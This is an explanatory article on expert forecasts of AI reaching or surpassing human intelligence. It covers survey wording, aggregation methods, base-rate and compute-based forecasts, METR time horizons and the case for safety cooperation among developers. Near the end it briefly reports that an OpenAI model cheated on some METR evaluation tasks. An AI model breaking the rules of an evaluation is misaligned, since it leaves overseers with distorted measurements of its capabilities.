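# Expert estimates of the chance that AI surpasses human intelligence, and the case for safety cooperation among its developers

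## What is being estimated, and what cooperation means

Since the 1960s, researchers have tried to estimate how likely machines are to outperform people at tasks in general, not just at particular games or calculations, and when that might happen. They have polled one another, extrapolated trends in computing and, more recently, recruited people with good forecasting records. In a related debate that began around 2013, some researchers argue that frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time, should cooperate on safety instead of racing. How urgent that argument seems depends partly on the estimates, which depend heavily on how the question is worded.

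### Names for the event

In 2016, 2022 and 2023, researchers ran a large survey of their colleagues about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the 2016 round, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round. In each round, the core wording was that HLMI exists once unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Grace and colleagues told respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself the qualification, such as sitting on a jury, and to think about feasibility rather than adoption. If machines could do all of a nurse's work, that would count even if hospitals kept hiring nurses.

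Other respondents in the same surveys were asked about full automation of labor, the point when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. In 2023, the forecasts gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation by 2116. A journalist could accurately report either date from the same survey. Grace and colleagues do not know why the dates are about seventy years apart, since a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. Perhaps people picture physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or start thinking about adoption, or grow more cautious after considering individual jobs such as truck driver and surgeon.

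Artificial general intelligence (AGI), the more popular and looser term, roughly means AI that matches or beats skilled people across most cognitive work. OpenAI's charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult as the standard. It divides that standard into ten abilities worth ten points each, deliberately leaving out motor skills. GPT-5, a leading model of 2025, scored 57 out of 100, with zero for storing new long-term memories.

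Critics question both "human" and "cognitive" in such definitions. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" has no fixed meaning, because people differ in schooling, ability and tools, and nobody has agreed which tasks to count or how to add them up. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that "cognitive tasks" seems to exclude physical ones like locomotion. Forecasters can avoid much of this by stipulating a definition. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI for its panel as a commercially available system that beats the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. Those thresholds are arbitrary, but they give forecasters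 the same question to answer.

Public claims about AGI are seldom that detailed. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". Neither gave a definition or a test, as the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out. Huang had earlier counted as AGI an AI agent that builds a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, explains some of the confusion by separating breadth from level of ability. A pocket calculator is superhuman within a narrow range, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. AGI has therefore existed for several years by some older definitions but does not yet exist by others.

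Superintelligence means AI that far outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, which is close to the wording of the *Statement on Superintelligence*, a petition against building it. In the 1960s, the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that would surpass anyone at every intellectual activity, according to CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. Some definitions are broader. The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the petition, wrote only of "most cognitive tasks" in *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill before the US Congress from Sanders and Casar, includes any system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. Most people would call such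 a system AGI, and it would arrive sooner than superintelligence in the stricter sense.

Suppose a company releases an AI that does all desk work better and more cheaply than any professional. It drafts contracts, designs bridges and runs the payroll, but no robot under its control can fix a leaking pipe.

| The event, as worded | Has it happened? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI: every task | No | Fixing the pipe is a task |
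| Full automation of labor: every occupation | No | No machine can replace the plumber |
| AGI: most economically valuable work | Probably | It depends how much of the economy's value is physical |
| AGI: a well-educated adult's cognition | Very likely | Motor skills do not count |
| AGI: top professionals in non-physical jobs | Yes | Plumbing falls outside the question |
| Superintelligence: essentially all cognitive tasks | Perhaps | It depends how far the AI outperforms the best humans |

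A machine could be superintelligent and still fall short of HLMI. Someone who expects an AI desk worker in 2029 and a robot plumber in 2050 could honestly give either year as the date when AI surpasses people. The definition of HLMI also varies. In the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, it covers cognitive tasks only, and the forecasters' median date for it is 2030.

### Whether, when, how fast and how bad

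Even when the definition is fixed, reports tend to run several questions together. Whether AI will ever surpass people is a separate question from when, although a single median year can look like an answer to both. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel for the chance that, before 2100, most panelists will agree that AGI exists, and then for the year, assuming that they do. The year is therefore a conditional forecast. The experts' median answers were 80% and 2050. Someone who gave both answers would put the overall chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. For that person, the overall chance would reach 50% later, when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5). The experts' conditional forecast reached 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, so that date falls between those years.

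Someone can expect HLMI soon and still expect slow progress from there to superintelligence. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked some respondents to assume that HLMI exists and estimate the chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years and within thirty. The median answers were 10% and 60%. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments) a narrower question: if AI matches top human researchers at various AI research tasks by 2027, how likely is it that AI progress then more than triples in speed?

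None of this settles whether the result would be catastrophic. AI Impacts asked about that separately, again assuming that HLMI will exist, and the median respondent put 5% on extremely bad long-run outcomes such as human extinction and 10% on extremely good ones. Someone who sees a 90% chance that AI surpasses humans could hold almost any view about the chance of disaster. News coverage makes the two easy to confuse. The CBS News report includes an Anthropic researcher's estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade, the AI Futures Project's range of one to ten years for superintelligence, and the physicist Max Tegmark's estimate of "way above 50%" for losing control of it, assuming a completely unfettered race. These figures measure different things, so none can confirm or contradict the others.

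### Putting a number on something without precedent

Expert estimates of the chance that AI surpasses human intelligence are subjective probabilities, which express how strongly someone believes something. There are no past cases to count, as an insurer can count house fires. The estimates can be read as the odds at which someone would bet, so a person who says 20% by 2035 should pay up to 20 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the event happens by then. Two people with the same evidence can disagree without either making a mistake in arithmetic. But it is an error to give an event a lower chance of happening by 2045 than by 2035. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues found 196 participants whose probabilities fell over time, and removed those answers.

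A 20% forecast can be checked only as part of a large set of such forecasts, in which about a fifth of the events should happen. Forecasters who name a date for AGI will usually also answer questions that resolve within a year or two. Some of these questions concern benchmark scores, and others concern the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do it. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* expected the best AI to score 14% on a hard programming test in 2026. Soon after the survey closed, a model scored 33% on one set of the test's problems.

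It is less clear how much a near miss like that reveals about 2050. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 did about as well on questions about 2025 as people who expected it later. This is not very surprising, since two forecasters can agree on next year's test scores but disagree entirely about how much the scores matter.

### From single answers to one curve

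Researchers can fix the probabilities and ask for years ("in how many years will the chance be 10%, 50%, 90%?"), or fix the years and ask for probabilities ("what is the chance within 10, 20, 40 years?"). A perfectly consistent person would give the same forecast either way. When Grace and colleagues gave each format to half of their respondents, the point at which HLMI had a 50% chance was 17 years away with fixed probabilities and 34 years away with fixed years. They do not know which format is more accurate, so they weighted the two equally to get the published date of 2047, 24 years after the survey.

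To combine the answers, Grace and colleagues first fit a smooth curve to each person's three points. They use the gamma distribution, a family of curves that rise from zero today towards 100%, with two adjustable numbers that set the shape. A curve with only two adjustable numbers usually can't pass through all three points, so they choose the one that minimizes the squared errors, which sometimes gives strange results. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found a respondent who had said 90% by 150 years but whose fitted curve gave 99.98%. Using curves that pass exactly through every point barely changes the combined result, though. It is more awkward that every gamma curve eventually approaches 100%, because this assumes that the event will happen. For people who wrote "never", they entered 100 million years.

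The last step is to average the heights of all the curves at each year. For example, suppose three invented respondents, Ana, Ben and Chloe, reach even odds after 10, 50 and 200 years. Each person's answers fit the simplest gamma curve, in which the chance by year *t* is 1 − 2^(−*t*/*m*), where *m* is the person's even-odds year.

| Years from now | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Mean curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
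| 10 | 50% | 13% | 3% | 22% |
| 20 | 75% | 24% | 7% | 35% |
| 50 | 97% | 50% | 16% | 54% |
| 100 | 100% | 75% | 29% | 68% |
| 200 | 100% | 94% | 50% | 81% |

Ben is the median respondent throughout. His curve reaches 50% after 50 years, and the mean curve does so after about 40. The curves later cross, and Ben's reaches 90% after 166 years while the mean curve takes about 355, because Chloe's low estimates pull it down. Adamczewski saw this crossing in all six of the survey milestones he plotted, with the median below the mean at first and above it later. If Chloe had said "never", Ben's 50% date would not change, but the mean curve would reach 50% only after about 54 years and would level off at 67%.

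Averaging the years instead of the probabilities works badly because a few huge answers dominate the mean. The mean answer for a 50% chance of full automation was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70. Averaging probabilities has the opposite weakness of nearly ignoring extreme views. The mean of 1% and 10% is 5.5%, and if the first person becomes ten times more sceptical and answers 0.1%, the mean only falls to 5.05%. The geometric mean of the odds would fall from 3.2% to 1.0%, but it becomes zero if anyone's curve is at zero. Adamczewski prefers the median, with very low confidence that it is an improvement, and cares more about showing the spread of opinion beside whichever curve is published.

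### The ladder of cooperation

Race dynamics are competitive pressures that lead each developer to spend less on safety than it would if rivals held back too. Safety cooperation is joint action by competing developers against that pressure or the dangers it worsens, and some forms demand more of a company than others. The least demanding is sharing incident reports, so that one developer's failure warns the others; the main drawback is embarrassment. Testing each other's models demands more, because each company lets a competitor look for faults in its product before or after release. Common standards go further, requiring every company to run the same tests and meet the same thresholds even when a launch is late. The most demanding form is an agreed limit on how quickly the companies build more capable systems. Each company then gives up the thing it competes on, and the agreement is worth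 little unless it can check that its rivals are doing the same.

OpenAI's charter makes promises at both ends of this ladder. The company promised to share safety, policy and standards research, and to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger for the second promise would be a better-than-even chance of success within the next two years. That condition depends on a subjective probability that AI will outperform humans at "most economically valuable work" by a deadline, and two honest people could easily disagree about whether it had been met. By 2026 the company had restated its aims in *Our principles*, which heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes as more conciliatory and more political. In it, the company expects periods of working with governments and other AGI efforts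 to solve serious safety problems before it proceeds further.

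## Surveys of AI researchers, from the first polls to 2026

In 1965, I. J. Good argued that an "ultraintelligent machine", one that beats people at every intellectual activity, could design better machines than people can, because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. Its successors could do the same, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, which did not happen. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, recall that the field's founders were soon promising human-level AI within a few decades. They add that predictions tend to land about 25 years ahead, no matter when people make them.

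Polls began soon after Good's paper. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists how many years it would take for computers to show intelligence "at adult human level". On his graph, nobody chose five years, 1% chose ten, 17% twenty, 19% fifty and 25% more than fifty. Those shares add up to only 62%, and Michie did not publish enough detail to explain the rest. He also asked about the risk that machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered called it negligible, and most of the others called it substantial.

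In 2006 the organisers of AI@50, a conference at Dartmouth College, polled an audience that included every living participant of the 1956 meeting that launched the field. Asked when machines would simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence, 50 of the 123 respondents chose "more than 50 years" and another 50 chose "never". Three years later, 21 people at a conference on AGI gave even odds of Nobel-level research by machines by 2045. In 2011, 35 people at another specialist conference gave even odds of human-level machine intelligence by 2050. The polls differed in both their questions and their audiences. Simulating every aspect of the mind may be harder than matching its results, and people who attend a conference on building AGI seldom think it impossible.

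### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

Müller and Bostrom tried to get round this by asking several audiences the same thing. Between November 2012 and May 2013 they polled four groups about HLMI, a term they chose because nobody yet associated it with a school of thought. Their HLMI could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". That is a much lower bar than in the later surveys, where machines must beat human workers at every task and cost less. (One expert still wrote back to object that nobody could say what a typical human is.)

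| Group | Answers | Response rate | Even odds of HLMI by | Chance of superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 2048 | 60% |
| AGI conferences | 72 | 65% | 2040 | 90% |
| Greek association of AI researchers | 26 | 10% | 2050 | 55% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 | 29% | 2050 | 50% |
| All | 170 | 31% | 2040 | 75% |

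The combined median of 2040 depends heavily on attendees of the AGI conferences, who gave 72 of the 170 answers. Müller and Bostrom summarise the estimate as 2040 to 2050. They had organised or hosted the events that the first two groups attended, which probably explains why those groups replied much more often.

The overall median answers were 2022 for a 10% chance of HLMI and 2075 for a 90% chance. The 2075 figure excludes 28 people who said the chance would never reach 90%. Counting them as very late answers would push the median later. Nearly 18% of respondents ticked a box saying that no research method would ever contribute to HLMI, which is hard to reconcile with only 4% saying that the chance of HLMI would never reach 50%.

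The last column gives respondents' estimates of the chance that, once HLMI exists, machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions. The overall median was only 10% for the first two years. The groups disagreed far more about this step than about the date of HLMI itself. The average chance of an existential catastrophe, again assuming HLMI, was 24% among the AGI conference-goers and 8% among the most-cited authors. These figures are rough because each group had only a few dozen people, but they suggest that the choice of experts affects estimates of when HLMI will arrive less than estimates of what will follow.

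### Four rounds of one survey

Since 2016, Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues have surveyed every researcher they can reach who has recently published at leading venues, rather than polling conference audiences. The venues were two machine-learning conferences at first, and since 2023 have been five AI conferences and a journal. The questions have stayed almost identical, so a change between two rounds means more than a difference between unrelated polls.

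| Survey | Respondents | Even odds of HLMI | Even odds of full automation of labor | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The dates for the first three rounds come from Grace and colleagues, although AI Impacts' preliminary write-up, *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, put HLMI at 2059 in the second round. AI Impacts published the fourth round only in September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and the dates for that round come from a summary by Portfolio, a Hungarian financial news site. AI Impacts sent the fourth survey to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies (10%), then removed people it had invited by mistake. The answers were 21 months old when published, so they predate everything AI developers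 released in 2025 and 2026.

Between the first two rounds, in 2019, Zhang and colleagues ran a separate survey of machine-learning researchers with somewhat different questions and got even odds by 2060. The date therefore hardly moved for six years, then came thirteen years closer between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023. If researchers always put human-level AI the same distance away, the pattern Müller and Bostrom warned about, the date would have slipped from 2061 to 2067 by 2022. Over the whole series, the distance to even odds fell from 45 years to 18. The obvious explanation for the jump is ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched between those two rounds, though a survey like this can't separate its effect from those of other events that year. The larger pool of venues is probably not responsible, because researchers from the four new venues gave similar answers to those from the original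 two.

However, forecasts for particular skills moved oddly little. In 2023 Grace and colleagues also asked when AI would manage each of 39 tasks, such as folding laundry or building a payment website. Respondents gave all but six at least even odds within ten years, one exception being a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics. For the 32 tasks that also appeared in 2022, the predicted dates moved an average of one year earlier, compared with 13 years for HLMI and 48 for full automation. Of the 18 tasks also in the 2016 survey, 15 had later predicted dates in 2023. Grace and colleagues kept tasks on the list even if they thought AI had already done them, and the dates for such tasks had little room to move earlier. Even so, respondents don't seem to base their HLMI dates on forecasts for the individual skills that HLMI would need.

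Respondents also estimated how much of the progress needed for human-level performance in their own area had occurred since they began working in it. Projecting that rate forward gives a median of 19 years from 2023 to human-level performance, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far below the 93 for full automation. The projection does not account for acceleration, although 60% of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area. It also covers one research area at a time, so it is a weak check on either date.

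The surveys have also asked about Good's argument. Grace and colleagues described a feedback loop in which AI does nearly all research and development and, in less than five years, makes technological progress more than ten times faster. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that in the 2016 round, half of respondents thought this argument unlikely to be broadly correct and 29% thought it likely. The median answer in 2022 and 2023 was "about even".

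A newer but much smaller poll gave earlier dates. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews questioned 103 researchers online, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. It defined AGI as a system at least as good as a well-trained person at a wide range of intellectual tasks. About 22% of respondents said that AGI already existed, and another 44% expected it within five years. Just over half said that AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough. These groups must overlap by at least 18% of respondents, who either expect a breakthrough within five years or believe that one has already happened. Since the definition leaves out physical work, the results don't show that HLMI has come closer since 2024.

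### Why two similar questions get such different dates

In every round, researchers have predicted full automation of labor more than half a century after HLMI, even though HLMI should lead to it almost directly. The two questions went to random subsets of the same pool, so differences between respondents cannot explain the gap.

The gap also appears in the raw answers, which Adamczewski lists for 2023, so the curve-fitting does not explain it either. Among people who named a year for each probability, the median time to a 50% chance was 20 years for HLMI and 70 years for full automation. Among those who gave a probability for each year, the median chance within 20 years was 30% for HLMI and 2% for full automation.

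The questions use different words, "task" and "occupation", and also have different preambles. Only the HLMI question tells people to assume that science continues without major disruption. This probably explains little of the gap, unless respondents think a disaster quite likely. The preparation for the full automation question seems more important. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents forecast the automation of four jobs, then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated and said when machines could do it.

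Someone who has just estimated that machines will not match midwives until 2120 can hardly say that all jobs will be automatable by 2050. HLMI likewise arrives only when machines can do the last task, but respondents asked about HLMI are not prompted to think of a hard one. They may be picturing an ordinary task, which would make their dates too early for the definition of HLMI. The list of occupations may also make people too cautious. AI Impacts could test this by asking about HLMI after similar questions about hard tasks.

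Rewording the question moves the answer by 56 years, about three times the distance from the 2024 survey to its own HLMI date, so both dates are uncertain by decades until someone explains the gap. Changes over time under a fixed wording are better evidence, because any bias from the wording should be similar in each round. Both dates moved earlier in 2023 and again in 2024. But the date for full automation had moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, so it is unstable. Adamczewski's charts suggest this is because respondents are split. Many put the chance of full automation by 2080 or 2100 near zero, and many others put it near 100%. If a modest number moved from one group to the other, the average could cross 50% decades earlier or later.

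Adamczewski thinks AI Impacts should treat the two questions as one and publish a single result. Giving them equal weight and taking the median, he gets a 20% chance by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103. The published HLMI curve reaches 80% in 2110, and the one for full automation reaches it in 2843. He worries that two headline dates let people pick the one they prefer. Of the first twenty articles he found citing the 2023 survey, six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both dates and thirteen gave neither.

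One could object that 2073 averages two incompatible answers and represents nobody's opinion. Adamczewski replies that AI Impacts already averages the fixed-year and fixed-probability answers, which also differ widely, so anyone who rejects averaging across wordings should reject the published dates too. He concedes that a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable". Merging the questions prevents anyone from quoting 2042 or 2047 as the view of the field, but we still can't tell which group of respondents understood the question better. The range of opinion may be more informative than any single date. On the merged question, a quarter of respondents gave less than a 1% chance by 2048 and another quarter gave more than 60%.

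### Catastrophe, pace and safety research

AI Impacts also asks, without assuming HLMI, for the chance that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, when the average was about 18%, according to Portfolio. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. The 2024 average is close to the 18% for existential catastrophe in Müller and Bostrom's survey, but their respondents were assuming that HLMI would exist, so the match is not evidence that opinion has stayed the same.

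A quarter of the 2024 respondents put the chance at 1% or less. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania concludes from this spread that the field agrees on nothing, so outsiders have no consensus to defer to. Many individual respondents are also uncertain. In 2023, 68% thought HLMI was more likely to have good outcomes than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Among the pessimists, 59% gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance.

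Wording also affects these answers. In 2023, some respondents answered a narrower question that covered only catastrophes caused by human inability to control advanced AI. Their median was 10%, twice the median for catastrophes from any AI advances, although the narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one. Mentioning control may have brought a specific scenario to mind.

AI researchers agree to some extent about the danger of AI, but they disagree about how fast it should be developed. AI Impacts asked in 2024 which global pace of development over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic. Respondents split evenly between faster and slower, at 34% each, and 29% chose the current pace. Support for "much slower" rose from 5% in 2023 to 9% in 2024.

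More safety research is much less controversial, and 72% of respondents wanted more or much more of it in 2024. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which reports other results from the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, gives 68%, up from 47% in the 2016 round. The 2019 survey defined safety research broadly, as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend, so researchers with no fear of extinction could easily support it.

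Respondents in 2024 also worried more about familiar harms. 83% had substantial or extreme concern about AI making false information easier to spread, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals. In a survey of more than 4,000 researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in a free-text answer. Portfolio rightly finds no contradiction here, since a person can think a disaster 10% likely and still worry mostly about other things.

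### Who answers, and how the questions steer them

Nine in ten of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2024 did not take part. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace defends the 2023 survey's 15% response rate. She cites an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median rate of 26%, but an expected rate of about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues had a 4% response rate. These comparisons show that AI Impacts' rate is normal for a survey of this size, but the results could still be unrepresentative if the people who ignored it think differently from the people who answered.

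Grace has better evidence on that point, at least for the question about extinction. The 2023 invitation said only that the survey was about the future of AI progress. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit over the questions about human extinction. Only 10% said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Respondents who had thought about that impact little or not at all gave the same median chance of extinction or disempowerment as everyone else, 5%. An excess of worried enthusiasts among the respondents is therefore unlikely to explain that median.

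The dates could still be biased. A researcher who considers human-level AI a fantasy might well delete an email about the future of AI progress, whether or not it mentions risk. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, notes that surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. AI Impacts found one skew in the other direction. People who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI sooner than average but were only 84% as likely to answer, so correcting for this alone would have given a slightly earlier date.

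The sample probably includes too few researchers from frontier developers. AI Impacts finds its respondents through conference papers and journal articles, and Portfolio reports its view that these companies publish less and less there. The survey therefore tends to miss people who have seen unreleased models. They might give earlier dates, but they also have more reason than most to believe in their employers' plans, so including them would not necessarily make the forecast more accurate.

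In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, points out that AI Impacts leaves out the main conferences on AI ethics. She ignored her invitation, as she does most requests for unpaid work from strangers, and suspects that respondents are disproportionately junior people who get less email. AI Impacts does pay respondents about $50 each, though that may not be enough to persuade a senior scientist.

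Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part because many seemed to come from an "AI-doomer" perspective. He objected in particular to questions in which respondents had to assume that HLMI will exist. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, answered but regretted it, because the survey asks about extinction without describing how it would happen. Other critics told Scientific American that AI Impacts' funding, some of it from groups that campaign on existential risk, may have influenced the framing.

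Grace replies that such work is easy to fund, so she has little reason to please donors, and that much of the money goes on paying respondents to reduce bias. She also notes that half of the respondents answered questions about everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before they saw extinction mentioned. Dietterich's objection is fair for the questions that assume HLMI, but the main extinction question and the questions about dates don't include that assumption. Van Erven's is harder to answer, because the survey combines extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and Grace accepts that nobody knows how respondents divide their 5% or 10% between the two. She suspects that the share for literal extinction is low.

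Estimates of catastrophe may also depend on how people handle small probabilities. Grace cites an experiment by Karger and colleagues (2023) in which respondents saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, before answering in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction were nearly a million times lower than those of people who gave percentages. Grace doubts that this undermines her survey. She argues that someone who believes the chance is tiny but feels obliged to enter a whole number would type 0 or 1, not 5, and that as far as she knows, nobody has replicated the effect. Her first point addresses rounding, but the examples may have lowered people's actual beliefs, just as a blank percentage box may raise them. AI Impacts could test this by giving the version with examples to a random part of its next sample.

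Dietterich also doubts that most respondents do careful risk analysis before they answer, and thinks the money would be better spent on such analysis. Grace largely agrees that the numbers are unreliable. She writes that researchers disagree so widely that most of them must be fairly inaccurate, although their combined judgment could still be good. She defends asking them anyway, partly because people used to claim that nobody who works on AI worries about extinction, and even rough answers are enough to show that this is false. But a policy that depends on whether HLMI arrives in 2042 or 2098 needs better evidence than these surveys can give.

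## The reasoning behind early and late dates

Survey respondents give a date without showing how they reached it. Other forecasters publish their reasoning, so readers can change an assumption and see how far the date moves. The oldest method just counts the years of failure so far. Later forecasters compared computers with brains, extended trends in what AI can do and, most recently, tried to model how AI speeds up AI research.

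### Counting years of failure

The simplest forecast uses only one fact about AI, that nobody has yet built a machine that outperforms people overall. It applies a rule from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, treating each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, *p*, and assuming that every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the outset. The chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which averages 1/(*n* + 1) over all values of *p*. The chance of *n* + *m* failures likewise averages 1/(*n* + *m* + 1). Dividing the second average by the first gives the chance that *m* more years of failure follow the first *n*. The chance of success within those *m* years is 1 minus that result, or *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1).

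AI researchers have gone 70 years without success since the Dartmouth meeting of 1956, so the chance of success in the next ten years is 10/81, or about 12%. Counting in months instead of years gives 12.5%, but the result depends heavily on the starting date.

| The count starts with | Years without success by 2026 | Chance in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Pascal's mechanical calculator, 1642 | 384 | 3% |
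| The Dartmouth meeting, 1956 | 70 | 12% |
| The deep-learning breakthrough in image recognition, 2012 | 14 | 40% |
| GPT-3, 2020 | 6 | 59% |

The rule doesn't determine which row is right. Someone who thinks that only large neural networks could ever have succeeded will start counting in 2012 or later, and someone who thinks the field still lacks a basic idea could argue that the count hasn't started. The rule also does badly when there are few trials. In 1956 it would have given a 91% chance of success within ten years.

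With the 1956 start, the rule reaches even odds in 2097, and each further year of failure delays that date by two years. The rule treats a year of breakthroughs the same as a year without progress. So 12% is a reasonable default for someone who knows nothing else about AI, but much more evidence is now available.

### Comparing computers with brains

In the 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec was estimating when computers would match the brain's processing power. The most detailed forecast of this kind is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), written at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. "TAI" stands for transformative AI, which would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system, then projected when a developer could afford it.

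Cotra's central guess was that a brain performs about 10^15 operations a second. A person has lived for about 10^9 seconds by the age of 32, so her low "anchor", the computation it takes to learn to be an adult, is roughly 10^24 operations. Her high anchor, about 10^41, is the computation in all the nervous systems that evolution went through to produce us. She put most weight on anchors between these two, which are estimates of what it would take to train a neural network about as powerful as a brain. To get a date, she assumed that chips would get cheaper, algorithms more efficient and budgets larger.

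Cotra's highest anchor requires 10^17 times as much computation as the lowest, a difference of about 56 doublings. If the computation a developer can afford, adjusted for better algorithms, doubles every year, developers could reach the lowest anchor about 56 years before the highest. The estimated date therefore depends mainly on how Cotra weighted the anchors, which was a matter of judgment.

Her weighted median was about 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040 and raised the chance by 2036 from 15% to 35%, partly because she now thought that AI able to automate AI research would be enough. In 2023 she gave a median of 2036 for a different event, AI that could do 99% of remote jobs.

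Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, released in 2023. That is twenty times the low anchor, yet GPT-4 could not do most desk jobs. This doesn't refute Cotra, who gave that anchor only 5% of the weight, but it illustrates the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2021 objection that engineers don't build minds the way evolution or childhood does, so the brain's consumption is a poor guide to what they will need. Forecasters can project fairly well how much computing power will exist, but they have little idea how much will be enough.

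### Extending the time horizon

By 2025, forecasters could look at how well AI systems performed on tasks. METR times skilled people on more than a hundred software tasks, has each AI model attempt every task six times, and fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as the tasks take people longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%, or 80% for a stricter version. It measures task difficulty, not how long the AI works, since AI agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

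*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, using a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) estimated that the doubling time was 196.5 days over the whole period and 130.8 days (a little over four months) since 2023.

In spring 2026 the longest 80% horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, or 54 times as long, and reaching it would take about 5.75 doublings. That is 23 months at a four-month doubling time and 40 months at seven. AI would then complete month-long software tasks four times in five by about spring 2028 or the second half of 2029. (Forecasters choose a month because it sounds like a real project. No definition of AGI mentions it.)

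The starting point of this calculation is getting harder to measure. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, had an interval of 5 to 66 hours.

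In June, cheating made measurement even harder. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol broke the rules on some tasks, and METR got a 50% horizon of about 11 hours if it scored those attempts as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and more than 270 hours if it scored them as successes. METR considers none of these figures robust. The lowest and highest are about 4.6 doublings apart, so at a four-month doubling time, the choice of scoring rule alone moves a forecast by a year and a half. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, still saw fast progress but found it harder to measure.

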